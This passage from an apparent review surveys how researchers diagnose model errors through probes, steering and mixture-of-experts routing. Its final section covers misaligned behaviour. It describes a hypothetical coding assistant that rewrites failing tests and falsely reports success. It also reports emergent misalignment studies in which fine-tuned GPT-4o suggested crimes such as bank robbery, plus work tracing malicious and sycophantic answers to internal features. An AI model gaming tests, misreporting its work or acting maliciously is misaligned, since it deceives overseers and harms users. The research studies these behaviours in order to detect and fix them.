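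The photograph in D has *d* = −0.05, almost midway between the classes, and the new readout would give "cat" a probability of 0.39, so this case is truly ambiguous. In E, *d* = 0.25 and that probability would be 0.90, so the representation was clear and the original readout was biased. If *d* had been −0.4, the new readout would also have given "dog" a high probability, and we would have to look for the fault earlier in the network.

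Changing the bias corrects the photograph in both networks, but it affects other pictures differently:

| Network | This photograph | Cats called "dog" | Dogs called "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, as trained | dog | 9% | 9% |
| D, with 0.2 added to the cat logit | cat | 6% | 13% |
| E, as trained | dog | 37% | 1% |
| E, without its bias | cat | 9% | 9% |

The correction slightly raises D's overall error rate but halves E's. A correction to the readout is therefore good evidence of bias only if it also helps on other pictures. E's lopsided errors are a useful hint, but outputs alone can't show whether the readout or the representation causes them.

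The recurrent network in *Characterising representation dynamics in recurrent neural networks for object recognition* (2023) behaved more like D, since the pictures it misclassified lay near the boundary between classes. It sorted pictures into 100 classes and gave an answer at each of ten time steps. For each misclassified picture, the researchers compared the network's activity with the output weights for the true class. To check that any similarity was specific to that class, they also compared the activity with the weights for the true classes of other pictures that had received the same wrong answer. If the network called both a cat and a lorry "dog", for example, they checked whether the cat's activity resembled the weights for "cat" more than those for "lorry". On average, the activity was more similar to the weights for the picture's own true class.

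Misclassified pictures also produced weaker activity. Training the network with output biases gave the same best accuracy, 53%, and removing them afterwards made no difference. The analysis covered only pictures that the network classified correctly at a later step, so pictures that it never got right may not contain such traces.

### Hidden answers and second choices

Later work has looked for traces of right answers in language models. A probe's success there is easy to overrate, because a model's answer is only its top choice and its logits may already rank the right answer a close second. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) therefore compared a decoder trained on the final internal state of Pythia-1.4B with one trained on the model's logits for the possible answers. On the fully trained model's errors, the study detected no advantage for the internal state.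 Most of these errors were not near ties. The right answer ranked second in only 43 of 193 errors, and it trailed the model's answer by a median of 1.6 logits. These results come from a single training run and one test template.

A probe can find more than the logits contain. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a model judged statements about where an ant would end up after a series of moves on a grid. On short paths, a probe scored 0.70 and the model's output margin scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. On paths too long for the model to follow, the scores were 0.58 and 0.54. But the paper also reports that when models wrote answers freely, ten simple features of the visible text predicted whether the answers were right at least as well as probes did.

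For factual questions, the result depends on what counts as knowing the answer. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports that an internal scoring method ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate in 9% of questions even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. By contrast, *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) treats most facts that models fail to give as missing knowledge. Its probe could tell from the internal activity that a fact was unknown, which is different from finding the fact. The two results are compatible, because the scoring method in *Inside-Out* only had to recognise the right answer among candidates, which is easier than recalling it. Even partial recall may not be enough, since most answers in *On the Tip of the Tongue* were still wrong after an intervention had restored their first token.

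### Four attempts to correct medical triage

Finding the right answer inside a model would be more useful if researchers could then make the model give it. Basu, Patel and colleagues tested whether they could do this in *Interpretability without actionability* (March 2026), using medical triage, which means picking out patients who need urgent attention. They used 400 cases, 200 of which a physician wrote. Of those, 132 described hazards such as drug interactions and 68 were harmless. The other 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes, and only 12 of these described hazards. Three physicians judged every case independently and resolved disagreements by consensus.

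The researchers tested Qwen 2.5 7B, a general language model, and Steerling-8B, which passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts that a user can turn up or down. Both answered in free text, and a program counted a hazard as detected if the answer contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor".

Steerling detected 51 of the 144 hazards (35%) and raised 78 false alarms on the 256 harmless cases. Qwen detected 65 hazards (45%) and raised 40 false alarms. Overall, Steerling was wrong on 171 of the 400 cases and Qwen on 119. A probe on Qwen's internal activity reached an AUROC of 0.982 at the best layer and classified 96% of cases correctly, compared with 70% for Qwen's written answers.

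The team then tried four ways of correcting the missed hazards:

- In Steerling, they changed the 20 concepts most closely associated with each type of hazard.
- In Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder and set 20 hazard-related features to their average level in detected hazards, or to twice that level.
- They subtracted Qwen's average activity on missed hazards from its average activity on detected ones, and added the resulting direction at layer 22. They called this activation patching, although it did not copy activity from another run.
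- They added a direction calculated in almost the same way at layer 23, which they called a truthfulness separator vector.

The results for Steerling cover only the cases that the physician wrote:

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Sparse autoencoder features, either level | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
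| Direction at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Direction at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Direction at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Direction at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Changing Steerling's concepts did more harm than good. Switching hazard concepts off worked better than the other settings tried on them, but changing random concepts worked about as well, so the corrections probably came from disturbing the model in general. Changing the autoencoder's features had no effect, which Basu and colleagues attribute to later layers compensating for the change. But about 1,455 features were active on a typical token, so changing 20 may have been too few.

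The strongest steering at layer 23 produced a net gain of 15 detected hazards, though it left 76% of the missed ones uncorrected. At strength 1, a random direction corrected seven hazards and lost seven, much like the chosen direction. At strength 5, the random direction had a net loss of six while the chosen one had a net gain of ten, so strong steering seemed to have a specific effect. These counts leave out the harmless cases, so a model that called every message urgent would get a perfect score in this table.

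### How much did Qwen know?

Basu and colleagues subtract the 45% of hazards detected from the AUROC of 98.2% and describe the result as a 53-point gap between what Qwen "knows" and what it does. The two figures measure different things, because an AUROC depends only on how cases rank, while the detection rate also depends on the model's threshold. The invented network E, for example, has an AUROC of 0.97 but recognises only 63% of cats. Comparing the probe's accuracy of 96% with Qwen's 70% is fairer.

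The keyword program may also have wrongly counted many of Qwen's responses as misses. Qwen often gave advice in the third person, such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which the program didn't count. With a refined program, the detection rate rose from 45% to 73%, and missed hazards fell from 79 to 39. The researchers argue that this doesn't bias their estimates of the interventions' effects, because they used the same program before and after steering. But they also used its output to calculate the steering directions, which may therefore partly represent a way of phrasing advice.

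The probe's score is also hard to interpret because most hazards came from the physician and most harmless cases from real patients. A classifier using only the source of a message would get 320 of the 400 cases right, with an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe already reached 0.96 at the first layer it read, before the model could have done much reasoning about symptoms. Its input was an average over all the tokens in a message, so vocabulary alone could explain much of its success. Training and testing the probe only on the physician's cases would remove the difference in source.

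The study therefore supports a narrower claim than its title. These methods, each applied at one point in a small model, did not reliably turn readable information into better answers. It remains unclear whether the errors were readout errors. The title's phrase "without actionability" is also too broad under the definition in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026), which counts a finding as actionable if it guides decisions towards a goal outside interpretability. Basu and colleagues themselves suggest using a probe to flag messages for a doctor, which would qualify, though the probe would still have to do better than an ordinary text classifier.

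They also suggest changing the model's weights or steering several layers at once. Choosing a better direction might help too, since the one that best reveals a problem may not be the one that corrects it. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 2 2B with questions about real and invented places, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A probe separated the two perfectly from layer 5 onwards, but when the researchers added the difference between the average activations for invented and real places, the model made up more answers. They had more success with a direction based mainly on cautious opening words and rotated 15° towards one based on words of refusal. With it, the model declined 73% and 60% of questions in two new sets about invented things, with a false refusal rate of 1.8%.

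Replacing more of the activity can also work better than adding one direction. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), steering produced the intended action in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random direction did. Copying the whole internal state over 12 tokens from another run produced it in 20.8%. In the parentheses task, amplifying reliable components corrected nearly all the errors. A failed attempt at steering is therefore weak evidence that the information plays no part in the decision.

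### A sum that arrives too late for the check

Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, achieved a much larger correction after finding where the model needed the information. They gave four models, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion weights, short solutions to check, such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." All four could calculate the sum themselves with 100% accuracy. Each test paired a faulty solution with a correct one. When the wrong number appeared in only the equation or only the conclusion, the models judged between 59% and 99% of pairs correctly. But when the same wrong number appeared in both, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", Qwen-2.5-1.5B's accuracy was only 12%.

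The models were mostly checking whether the two numbers matched. Bertolazzi and colleagues found attention heads in the lower and middle layers, which they call consistency heads, that attended strongly from one number to the other when their digits agreed. Patching six of these heads with activity from a solution whose numbers disagreed made the model detect many more of the errors in which the two numbers matched.

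A probe helped explain why the model's own calculation didn't prevent these mistakes. In Qwen, the probe could read the correct sum only in the higher layers, after the middle layers had compared the two numbers. The researchers then copied activity from layer 22, at the first digit of the stated sum, and added it at layer 1, at the second digit. Accuracy on the consistent errors rose by about 81 points. The model could not have achieved this gain by calling every solution wrong, because it had to judge both solutions in a pair correctly.

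The model's verdict came from a separate computation that finished before the right sum was available. For the task of checking, this is closer to a wrong-pathway error than to a readout error. A probe on the last layers alone could have suggested a readout error, since the right sum was there and the verdict was wrong. The problems were very simple, the models were small, and the researchers wrote the solutions containing the mistakes, so the result doesn't show how models overlook their own mistakes.

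Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, studied a model's own errors. They trained probes on Gemma 2 2B's activity just before it answered three-digit additions, half of which it got wrong. In the last layers, one probe predicted the first digit of the model's answer and another predicted the first digit of the true sum, both with over 90% accuracy. Even if all the second probe's mistakes were on problems the model got wrong, it would still have predicted the right digit for about 80% of those problems.

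The probe might have been doing the addition itself. To check, Sun and colleagues tested an early layer where other probes could read the digits of both numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy. Probes for the sum did poorly there and became accurate only in deeper layers. The researchers concluded that the probes refine partial, noisy information about the sum rather than find a clean copy of the answer. This fits Wen and colleagues' finding that the correct column sum remains readable in longer additions.

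In other cases the model never reaches the answer. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) examined additions in which DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two much larger models, first had to recall both numbers. When the models were wrong, a decoder could usually still find the two numbers but almost never the sum. The sum was among the decoder's top candidates 10 to 16 times as often when the models were right. Correcting the readout could not have helped, because the models had recalled the numbers but failed to add them.

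### Mistakes that a probe can foresee

A model's internal activity can sometimes reveal a mistake before the model has written anything. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained a model the size of GPT-2 on synthetic word problems, such as finding how many backpacks a school has. Each problem mentioned many quantities, some irrelevant to the question. The researchers used probes to test whether the model's activity showed which quantities were necessary and which were ready to calculate. As a control, they trained the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

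The model sometimes reached the right answer but calculated quantities that it didn't need. In 51% to 83% of these cases, depending on the test, the probe had classified the quantity as necessary before the model began its solution. Over all quantities, the probe misclassified at most about 10%. The unnecessary steps therefore seem to come from a faulty plan rather than from chance in choosing the next word.

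Ye and colleagues looked at the first wrong quantity in each incorrect solution. They attribute these errors mainly to internal states that wrongly marked the quantity as ready, or as both ready and necessary. The figures only partly support this. The probe wrongly classed the quantity as ready in 23% to 43% of cases, and as both ready and necessary in 39% to 60%. So in most cases the model's internal activity correctly indicated that the quantity wasn't ready, and the model calculated it anyway. Those errors look more like late failures, in which the model didn't use the information it had.

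Sun and colleagues followed this up in Gemma, a model trained on ordinary text. Their probes predicted with over 90% accuracy whether Gemma would get an addition right, and probes trained only on bare sums were still about 85% accurate on the steps of word problems. The researchers then used one of these probes to decide when to ask Gemma to redo a step. The probe flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 correct ones. With the best wording of the request, Gemma corrected 21 of the 178 wrong steps and left all 22 correct ones unchanged.

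## Mixture-of-experts models: errors where the route is recorded

Probes and patching help researchers reconstruct which computation a model ran, but a mixture-of-experts model leaves an explicit record. Most of its layers contain many separate feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small component called a router sends each token through only a few of them. Researchers can therefore log exactly which experts ran before a wrong answer, then rerun the model with different ones. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, call mixture-of-experts the dominant design for scaling up language models, because it adds weights without adding much computation per token. Most experiments so far used open models with 7 to 35 billion weights, well behind today's strongest systems.

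### How a router selects experts

The router gives each expert *i* a score,

*s*(*i*) = *w*(*i*) · *x* + *b*(*i*)

where *x* is the token's current list of numbers, and *w*(*i*) and *b*(*i*) are learned weights. The *k* experts with the highest scores run and the others do nothing. In a common version, the layer then adds a weighted average of the selected experts' outputs to the residual stream. The weight of expert *i* is

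*g*(*i*) = *e*^*s*(*i*) / sum over selected *j* of *e*^*s*(*j*)

Qwen3-30B-A3B, which several of these studies use, has 48 such layers with 128 experts each and runs eight experts per layer for every token.

Suppose a model's last layer has four experts and runs two. Only two next tokens are possible, and the rest of the model favours neither. The last column gives the margin each expert would produce by itself:

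| Expert | Router score | Margin for the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −3.0 |

Experts 1 and 2 run, with weights of 0.62 and 0.38. The margin is about −0.25, so the right token gets a probability of 0.44 and the model errs. If expert 3 had run instead of expert 2, the weights would have been 0.69 and 0.31, the margin 0.60 and the probability 0.65. This is literally a wrong-pathway error, because expert 3, which most favoured the right token, never ran. If expert 3 had run and expert 2 had outweighed it, we would call the result a competition error.

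The log would record that expert 3 didn't run, but not whether it would have helped. If no expert in the layer favoured the right token, no other route could have corrected the answer. *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (Mars, 2026), a purely theoretical paper, distinguishes choosing the wrong specialist from having no suitable one. Telling the two apart requires running the experts that the router left out.

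### Routing errors in a tree of image classifiers

The link between route and answer is easiest to see when a whole picture takes a single path. In *Conditional Information Gain Networks*, Bicici, Keskin and Akarun (2018) built an image network shaped like a tree. At each fork, a small routing network sends the picture down one of two branches. Two levels of forks give four paths, each ending in its own classifier. They named "routing errors" as a cause of misclassification, since a picture may end up on a path that doesn't specialise in its class.

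Training rewards each fork for information gain, the amount by which the choice of branch reduces uncertainty about the class. One test used small pictures of ten equally common kinds of clothes, shoes and bags. The first fork mostly separated the shoes and bags (four classes) from the clothes (six). A perfect split between these groups would provide 0.97 of the 3.32 bits needed to identify the class. Later forks kept similar classes together, such as sneakers and ankle boots.

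In a network like this, the confusion matrix gives a clue about the route. A sneaker labelled "ankle boot" probably took the right path and was misclassified at the end of it, while one labelled "shirt" may well have taken the wrong branch at the first fork. Bicici and colleagues didn't report how many errors were of each kind, but one could find out by sending the misclassified pictures down the other branches.

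Their remedy was to make routing errors less harmful. For the first 25 passes through the training data, every picture took every path, so each classifier learned something about classes outside its speciality. After that, most pictures took a single path. The version whose routers used the classifier's own features averaged 92.36% accuracy on the clothing pictures, compared with 92.27% for a conventional network with almost four times as many weights. If the remedy works as intended, even here some pictures take the wrong path and still get the right label.

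### Why an expert is not a class circuit

Herbst and colleagues found that a language model's experts specialise in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, rather than in broad subjects such as biology or law. Such an expert contributes to many different answers, unlike a class circuit, which researchers define by the one answer it supports. A class circuit also includes attention heads, which the router's log does not record.

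Herbst and colleagues point out that a selected expert may output almost nothing, so they measure what the expert adds to the residual stream instead of relying on the router's weight.

Single experts can still matter a good deal. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), disabling one expert after "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" cut the probability of "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9%. That expert is important to the computation for this prompt, but a token in Qwen3-30B-A3B passes through 384 experts. Any "path for brain" would combine many of them, along with the attention heads.

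### The chosen route against 32 others

Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, tested directly whether routers choose well. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B solve 100 hard competition-style mathematics problems and kept one correct solution to each. For each token in a solution, they replaced the router's chosen set of eight experts at one layer with another set of eight, left everything else unchanged, and measured the probability of the solution's next token.

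They tried 32 alternative routes for each token. To generate each one, they added random noise to the scores of the 32 highest-scoring experts and selected the new top eight. All the routes therefore required the same amount of compute, and the alternatives were more likely to include experts that the router had already scored highly.

Yoon and colleagues grouped the tokens by their average probability under the alternative routes. Confident tokens averaged over 90%, fragile tokens 50% or less, and ambiguous tokens fell in between. These are the results for the last layer:

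| | Confident | Ambiguous | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Chosen route was the best of 33 | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Token's probability, chosen route | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
| Token's probability, best route | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |

The choice of route matters a lot on fragile tokens, where the chosen route was almost never the best, but hardly matters on confident ones. On fragile tokens, the gap between the chosen and best routes was 11.4 points in the first layer, 12.8 in a middle layer and 20.4 in the last. In the last layers of three other models, it ranged from 11.8 to 24.9 points.

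These gaps overstate what a better router could achieve, because the researchers picked the best route after seeing which token came next. Suppose the probabilities that the 32 alternative routes give that token form a bell curve centred on the chosen route's probability, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of the 32 will then be about 21 points higher than the chosen route, which is roughly the gap on fragile tokens. A better route does exist for each token in this example, but a router would have to recognise it before seeing the next token.

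The figure of 0.8% also makes the router look worse than it is. The chosen route was among the best ten of the 33 for 36.7% of fragile tokens, compared with 30.3% expected by chance. It was middling, and was the single best less often than the 3% expected by chance, probably because the noise produces more unusual combinations of experts, which do very well or very badly more often than the standard one.

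A more basic limit on using the study to explain errors is that all the solutions were correct, and the model had written every one of the fragile tokens itself. A token can have a low probability just because several continuations were equally good, such as "so" and "thus". Yoon and colleagues chose correct solutions to have a known good token to score, and they acknowledge that the model may have picked some of those tokens by luck. Their experiment found missed opportunities to make a successful step more likely, but it didn't find the cause of any wrong answer.

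### Why training never scores the other routes

The way these models are trained gives good reason to expect them to miss better routes. For each token, the model runs one route and computes the loss, which measures how little probability it gave to the right token. Training then raises the score of each selected expert that did better than the mixture and lowers the scores of those that did worse.

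In the invented example, the mixture has a margin of −0.25. Expert 1 did better than this (0.2) and expert 2 did worse (−1.0), so training on this token would raise expert 1's router score and lower expert 2's. Expert 3 produced no output, so the loss contains no information about it and training doesn't adjust its score. After enough similar tokens, expert 2's score might fall below expert 3's and the router would then select expert 3, but this would happen just as readily if expert 3 were useless.

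Most training procedures also include a penalty for using some experts much more than others. The penalty brings neglected experts into use, but it depends only on the router's scores and how often each expert runs, as Yoon and colleagues show for several versions of it. It therefore carries no information about which expert would have helped with a particular token.

Researchers can improve routing somewhat without closing this gap. In *Cross-Entropy Guided Routing in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Nahshan, Daniel and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict its loss on each token and to avoid experts associated with high predicted loss. Average accuracy on four sets of multiple-choice questions rose by about 2.3 points in one model and 0.5 in another, compared with a control with the same number of weights. They still measured loss only on the route that ran, and they caution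 that their scores don't estimate what each expert would have done by itself.

### Retraining only the last router

Yoon and colleagues then checked whether a router could learn to find the better routes. They changed only the last layer's router, which holds less than 0.001% of the model's weights. In about 2,000 correct solutions, they sampled alternative routes for every token that was at all difficult for the model. If the best alternative beat the current route, they raised the scores of experts that were only in the alternative and lowered the scores of those that were only in the current route.

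Yoon and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B on 90 problems from two mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT, generating 160 answers to each problem. They measured pass@K, the chance that at least one of *K* answers is right. The retrained models did slightly better at most values of *K*, and for some values the difference was larger than the uncertainty from sampling the answers. That uncertainty doesn't account for the choice of problems or the randomness of training. They treat the result as a minimal check that rerouting can help at all.

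Their follow-up analysis makes it harder to say why the scores rose. When they ran the retrained router on the original model's solutions, it chose the best of the 33 routes for 1.9% of fragile tokens, up from 0.6%. Yet the average probability of fragile tokens fell from 37.5% to 35.0%. Some tokens had moved between groups, but the average over all tokens was close to 90% both before and after. The router had recovered almost none of the 20-point gap, as one would expect if much of the gap came from choosing the best route in hindsight.

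### When a different route does no harm

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs* that a change in routing is not enough to show that the new route caused a model's error. They tested this on models made by combining the weights of several specialised ones. The merged model selected a different set of experts from the specialised model in 26% to 54% of the choices they examined. They propose counting this as a routing failure only if another route, with all other weights unchanged, improves performance on the task.

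By that standard they found no reliable failures in the merged models. Restoring the specialist's routes didn't consistently improve the answers, and the size of the change in routing predicted no better than chance whether restoring a route would help with the next token. The merged model's own route was rarely the best of the 7 to 12 candidates they tried, but the specialist's route beat it only about half the time.

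Different sets of experts can also produce nearly the same combined output. Wang and colleagues compared the directions of the experts' outputs on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Even the most similar pair of old and new experts averaged only 0.04 to 0.10, but the complete mixtures averaged 0.90 to 0.98. Some of this similarity came from experts that both routes included, but random routes with the same overlap and weights were 0.11 to 0.15 less similar.

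The test could detect a routing failure. When the researchers scrambled the router scores in all 16 layers of OLMoE, a model with 7 billion weights, replaying the original routes raised accuracy on science questions by 27 to 33 percentage points. Scrambling a single layer had no consistent effect.

Results for other causes of changed routes are similarly mixed. In *Routing Divergence Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Influence in Same-Weight MoE Self-Distillation*, Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026) ran the same models with and without a worked example in the prompt. Inserting only the part of the difference between the two runs that was due to routing changed the model's top choice for 3.1% to 4.0% of tokens. Random noise of the same size caused 58% to 74% as many changes. By contrast, in *Detecting a Route Flip Is Easier Than Knowing Whether to Fix It*, Gu (2026) simulated storing OLMoE's memory of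 earlier tokens at low precision and attributed about a third of the resulting damage to changed routes.

### Factual errors and neglected experts

Hu, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening Dormant Experts*, tried rerouting on questions that models get wrong. They suspected that routers tend to select experts for common patterns over experts that store rare facts. Using ordinary web text, they disabled experts one at a time and measured how much the loss rose on difficult tokens. They then added a small bonus to the router's scores for the most important experts, and shifted some computation towards layers that seemed to matter more for facts.

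Average scores on tests of factual accuracy rose by about two points in Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B, and by more than five in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, while the total number of experts running stayed the same. Most of DeepSeek's gain came from TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. Its score fell slightly on TriviaQA, which asks for facts more directly.

Rerouting can therefore improve answers to some questions, but this is weak evidence that the right facts were stored in experts the router had left out. Each expert's bonus was the same for every question, so the method never identified an expert that held a missing fact. Showing that would require taking a single wrong answer and finding that activating one omitted expert produced the right fact, while activating others did not.

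### Routes copied from right and wrong steps

If wrong reasoning had a characteristic route, copying that route into another computation should carry over some sign of the error. In *RouteVerify*, Du, Rossi and Hu (2026) tested this in nine mixture-of-experts models, using 290 pairs of mathematical solutions. In each pair, one solution was correct and the other made its first mistake at a particular step. The researchers had the models judge that step "correct" or "incorrect" and measured how strongly they preferred "incorrect".

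The routing contained information about the mistake. In the eight models tested, a probe on the router scores separated right from wrong steps with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.88. A classifier that saw only the words of the step scored 0.74.

Du and colleagues then swapped router scores between the two solutions in a pair, leaving the text unchanged. When they did this in every layer with a router, the judgments moved towards the label of the solution that supplied the scores, and they moved further than random noise of the same size could explain. This doesn't prove that the routes carried the judgment, because here too general damage can look like a specific effect. Anything that weakens the model's confidence in both judgments moves each of them towards the other label.

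A stricter test ran the same judged step twice, once with router scores from a wrong step in a different problem and once with scores from a right step in that other problem. General damage from the swap should affect both runs equally and cancel out. Swapping the scores in a single layer produced no reliable difference between the runs in any of the nine models. Swapping them in all layers produced one only in GPT-OSS-20B, and it was small. The estimate for Gemma 4 was larger but too uncertain to count as reliable, so the results don't rule out an effect there.

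The same comparison did find differences elsewhere in the network. In eight of the nine models, copying the residual stream after a single layer made judgments depend on whether the source step was right or wrong. Copying the experts' combined output did so in five. Router scores are computed from the residual stream, so they can reflect a mistake encoded there even if the model doesn't use them to judge the step.

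These results are compatible with Yoon's. Both studies found that changing the route can change the output, but they asked different questions. Yoon and colleagues asked whether another route would have suited a particular token better, and they found large gains by searching 32 candidates using the known answer. Du and colleagues asked whether routes from wrong steps share something that makes a model judge an unrelated step more harshly, and they found that the source of a route seldom mattered. Each token could have its own better route even if mistakes had no typical one. The results would conflict only if Yoon's fragile tokens were evidence of a shared "error route", which that experiment didn't look for.

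Neither study traced a model's own wrong answer to its route. The solutions in Yoon's study were all correct, and Du's models judged steps the researchers supplied. A direct test would start from solutions the model got wrong, find the first wrong token and try other routes there. To avoid relying on hindsight, researchers would have to use some of the errors to learn a rule for choosing the route, then test it on the remaining errors and on tokens the model got right.

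## Investigations of misaligned behaviour: from a bad action to its cause

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to repair a program that fails its tests. The assistant rewrites the tests so that they pass, and reports that the program now works. It may have misread the request and thought the tests needed changing. It may have developed a habit in training of passing tests by any means that earned a reward, which researchers call reward hacking. Something in the prompt may have led it to play a character who cuts corners. Or it may have opened the wrong file. A clearer request would correct a misreading but not a habit, which needs a change to the rewards. Deleting a line from the prompt might remove the character, but it wouldn't stop the assistant from opening the wrong file.

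Misaligned behaviour is harder to study than misclassification. A classifier chooses from a fixed list, so every error has a margin between the chosen label and the correct one. An assistant can write anything, and researchers usually have another model grade its answers as acceptable or misaligned, so the number of errors depends on the grader's instructions. People may also disagree about the right answer, for instance about how far an assistant should go along with a user's beliefs. An assistant working by itself may take hundreds of steps before it does something harmful, and the decisive step may have come early, with everything afterwards following sensibly from it. Researchers can still measure a margin between two possible continuations at one step, but only after finding the step that mattered.

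The three types of error therefore apply only loosely to misaligned behaviour. If the machinery for a malicious character ran and the machinery for a helpful assistant hardly did, the failure resembles a wrong-pathway error. If suppressing the malicious machinery restores good answers, the failure looks more like competition. A pure readout error is harder to imagine in an act that takes planning.

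### Bad advice about cars and a taste for crime

In 2025 Jan Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI investigated its cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, such as health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They trained separate copies of GPT-4o on each set and tested them on 44 unrelated prompts. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted something illegal or unethical, but not if it only expressed a wish for more power.

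The copies trained on wrong answers became misaligned well beyond the subject they were trained on, while those trained on correct answers did not. For example, one copy trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money.

The behaviour was already evidence against the idea that the bad advice had merely removed GPT-4o's safety training, because a version that had never had any became about as misaligned as the rest. The researchers also produced the effect in a reasoning model, o3-mini, by rewarding it for wrong answers. A reward is only one number per answer and was unlikely to teach a malicious character from scratch, so they suspected that training had used something already in the model. Some of the models trained with these rewards mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

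Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on a middle layer of GPT-4o. They picked 1,000 features that had become more active on the 44 prompts after the bad training, and steered the original model by adding each feature's direction to the model's activations. They kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.

The strongest of these features, which the researchers named "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comic villain, and subtracting it from the badly trained copies suppressed their misalignment. The suppression is better evidence of what went wrong in those copies, because adding a direction associated with villains' speech would presumably make any model sound villainous. The researchers had also selected the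 ten features for having that effect.

Subtracting the feature brought back good answers, so the machinery for them must have survived, as in a competition error. But that machinery had also weakened. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found that the features that lost the most activity after the bad training included several for helpful assistants, and steering linked them to good behaviour.

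Copies with similar misalignment scores also differed internally. Training on obviously wrong advice tended to activate features for sarcasm and satire, and the resulting copies gave more absurd answers, while training on subtly wrong advice tended to activate a feature for understatement. No copy's behaviour matched the effect of any single feature, so "toxic persona" is at best the largest part of the explanation.

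After 35 steps of retraining on secure code, the copy that had learned from insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time. Retraining on correct health advice worked nearly as well (0.5%), but that copy still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, a difference that testing only for broad misbehaviour would have missed.

The feature also gave early warning of misalignment, because it was already much more active when only 5% of the training answers were bad and the copies still scored 0% for misalignment on the 44 prompts. Misalignment became visible at 25% bad answers for health advice and 75% for code.

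Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case. They knew which misbehaviour to look for, a grader could recognise it, and they had a copy of the model from just before a brief, narrow retraining. The features are probably not specific to GPT-4o, since *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025) reports early signs of similar ones in Llama and Qwen.

### Tracing an answer to its features

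The features that changed most during training need not be the ones that cause the misbehaviour, and often there is no earlier model to compare with. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, therefore worked with a single model. They looked for prompts to which it sometimes gave a good answer and sometimes a bad one, and asked which features favoured the bad answer. For each feature they computed

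attribution = −(*g* · *d*) × ((*a* − *ā*) · *d*)

Here *d* is the feature's direction, *a* is the model's activity at one token of the prompt, and *ā* is its average activity over many prompts. The gradient *g* describes how the loss on the answer would change if the activity changed slightly. The formula estimates how much the loss would rise if the feature were set to its average level.

Suppose a feature is 2 units above its average. Each unit lowers the loss on the bad answer by 0.3 and raises the loss on the good answer by 0.1. Its attribution is 0.6 for the bad answer and −0.2 for the good one, a difference of 0.8. Returning the feature to its average should make the bad answer less likely, relative to the good one, by a factor of *e*^0.8, or about 2.2. Another feature might lower the loss on the bad answer by 1.0 per unit but be at its average level on this prompt. Turning it up could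 cause the bad answer, but its attribution is zero because it contributed nothing here.

Using good and bad answers to the same prompt also avoids a weakness of the name-completion circuits, which came mostly from right answers and missed much of what produced the wrong ones. But the formula is an approximation, and a poor one when a feature's effect is far from proportional to its activity. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore checked the 100 highest-ranked features by steering the model with each and having GPT-5 grade the new answers.

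They tried this on two faults. They collected 35 pairs of answers from a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become broadly misaligned, and 148 pairs from another that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. In both cases, choosing features by attribution found more that could increase or reduce the fault than choosing them by change in activity. The features chosen by attribution also had a larger average effect.

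The same feature ranked first for both malice and excessive agreement, which look like separate problems from outside. Turning it up in a model with neither fault increased misaligned answers by 53% and unwanted endorsement by 40%, more than any other feature tested. The feature is most active on heated political argument, and the answers it produced were provocative and often used violent rhetoric.

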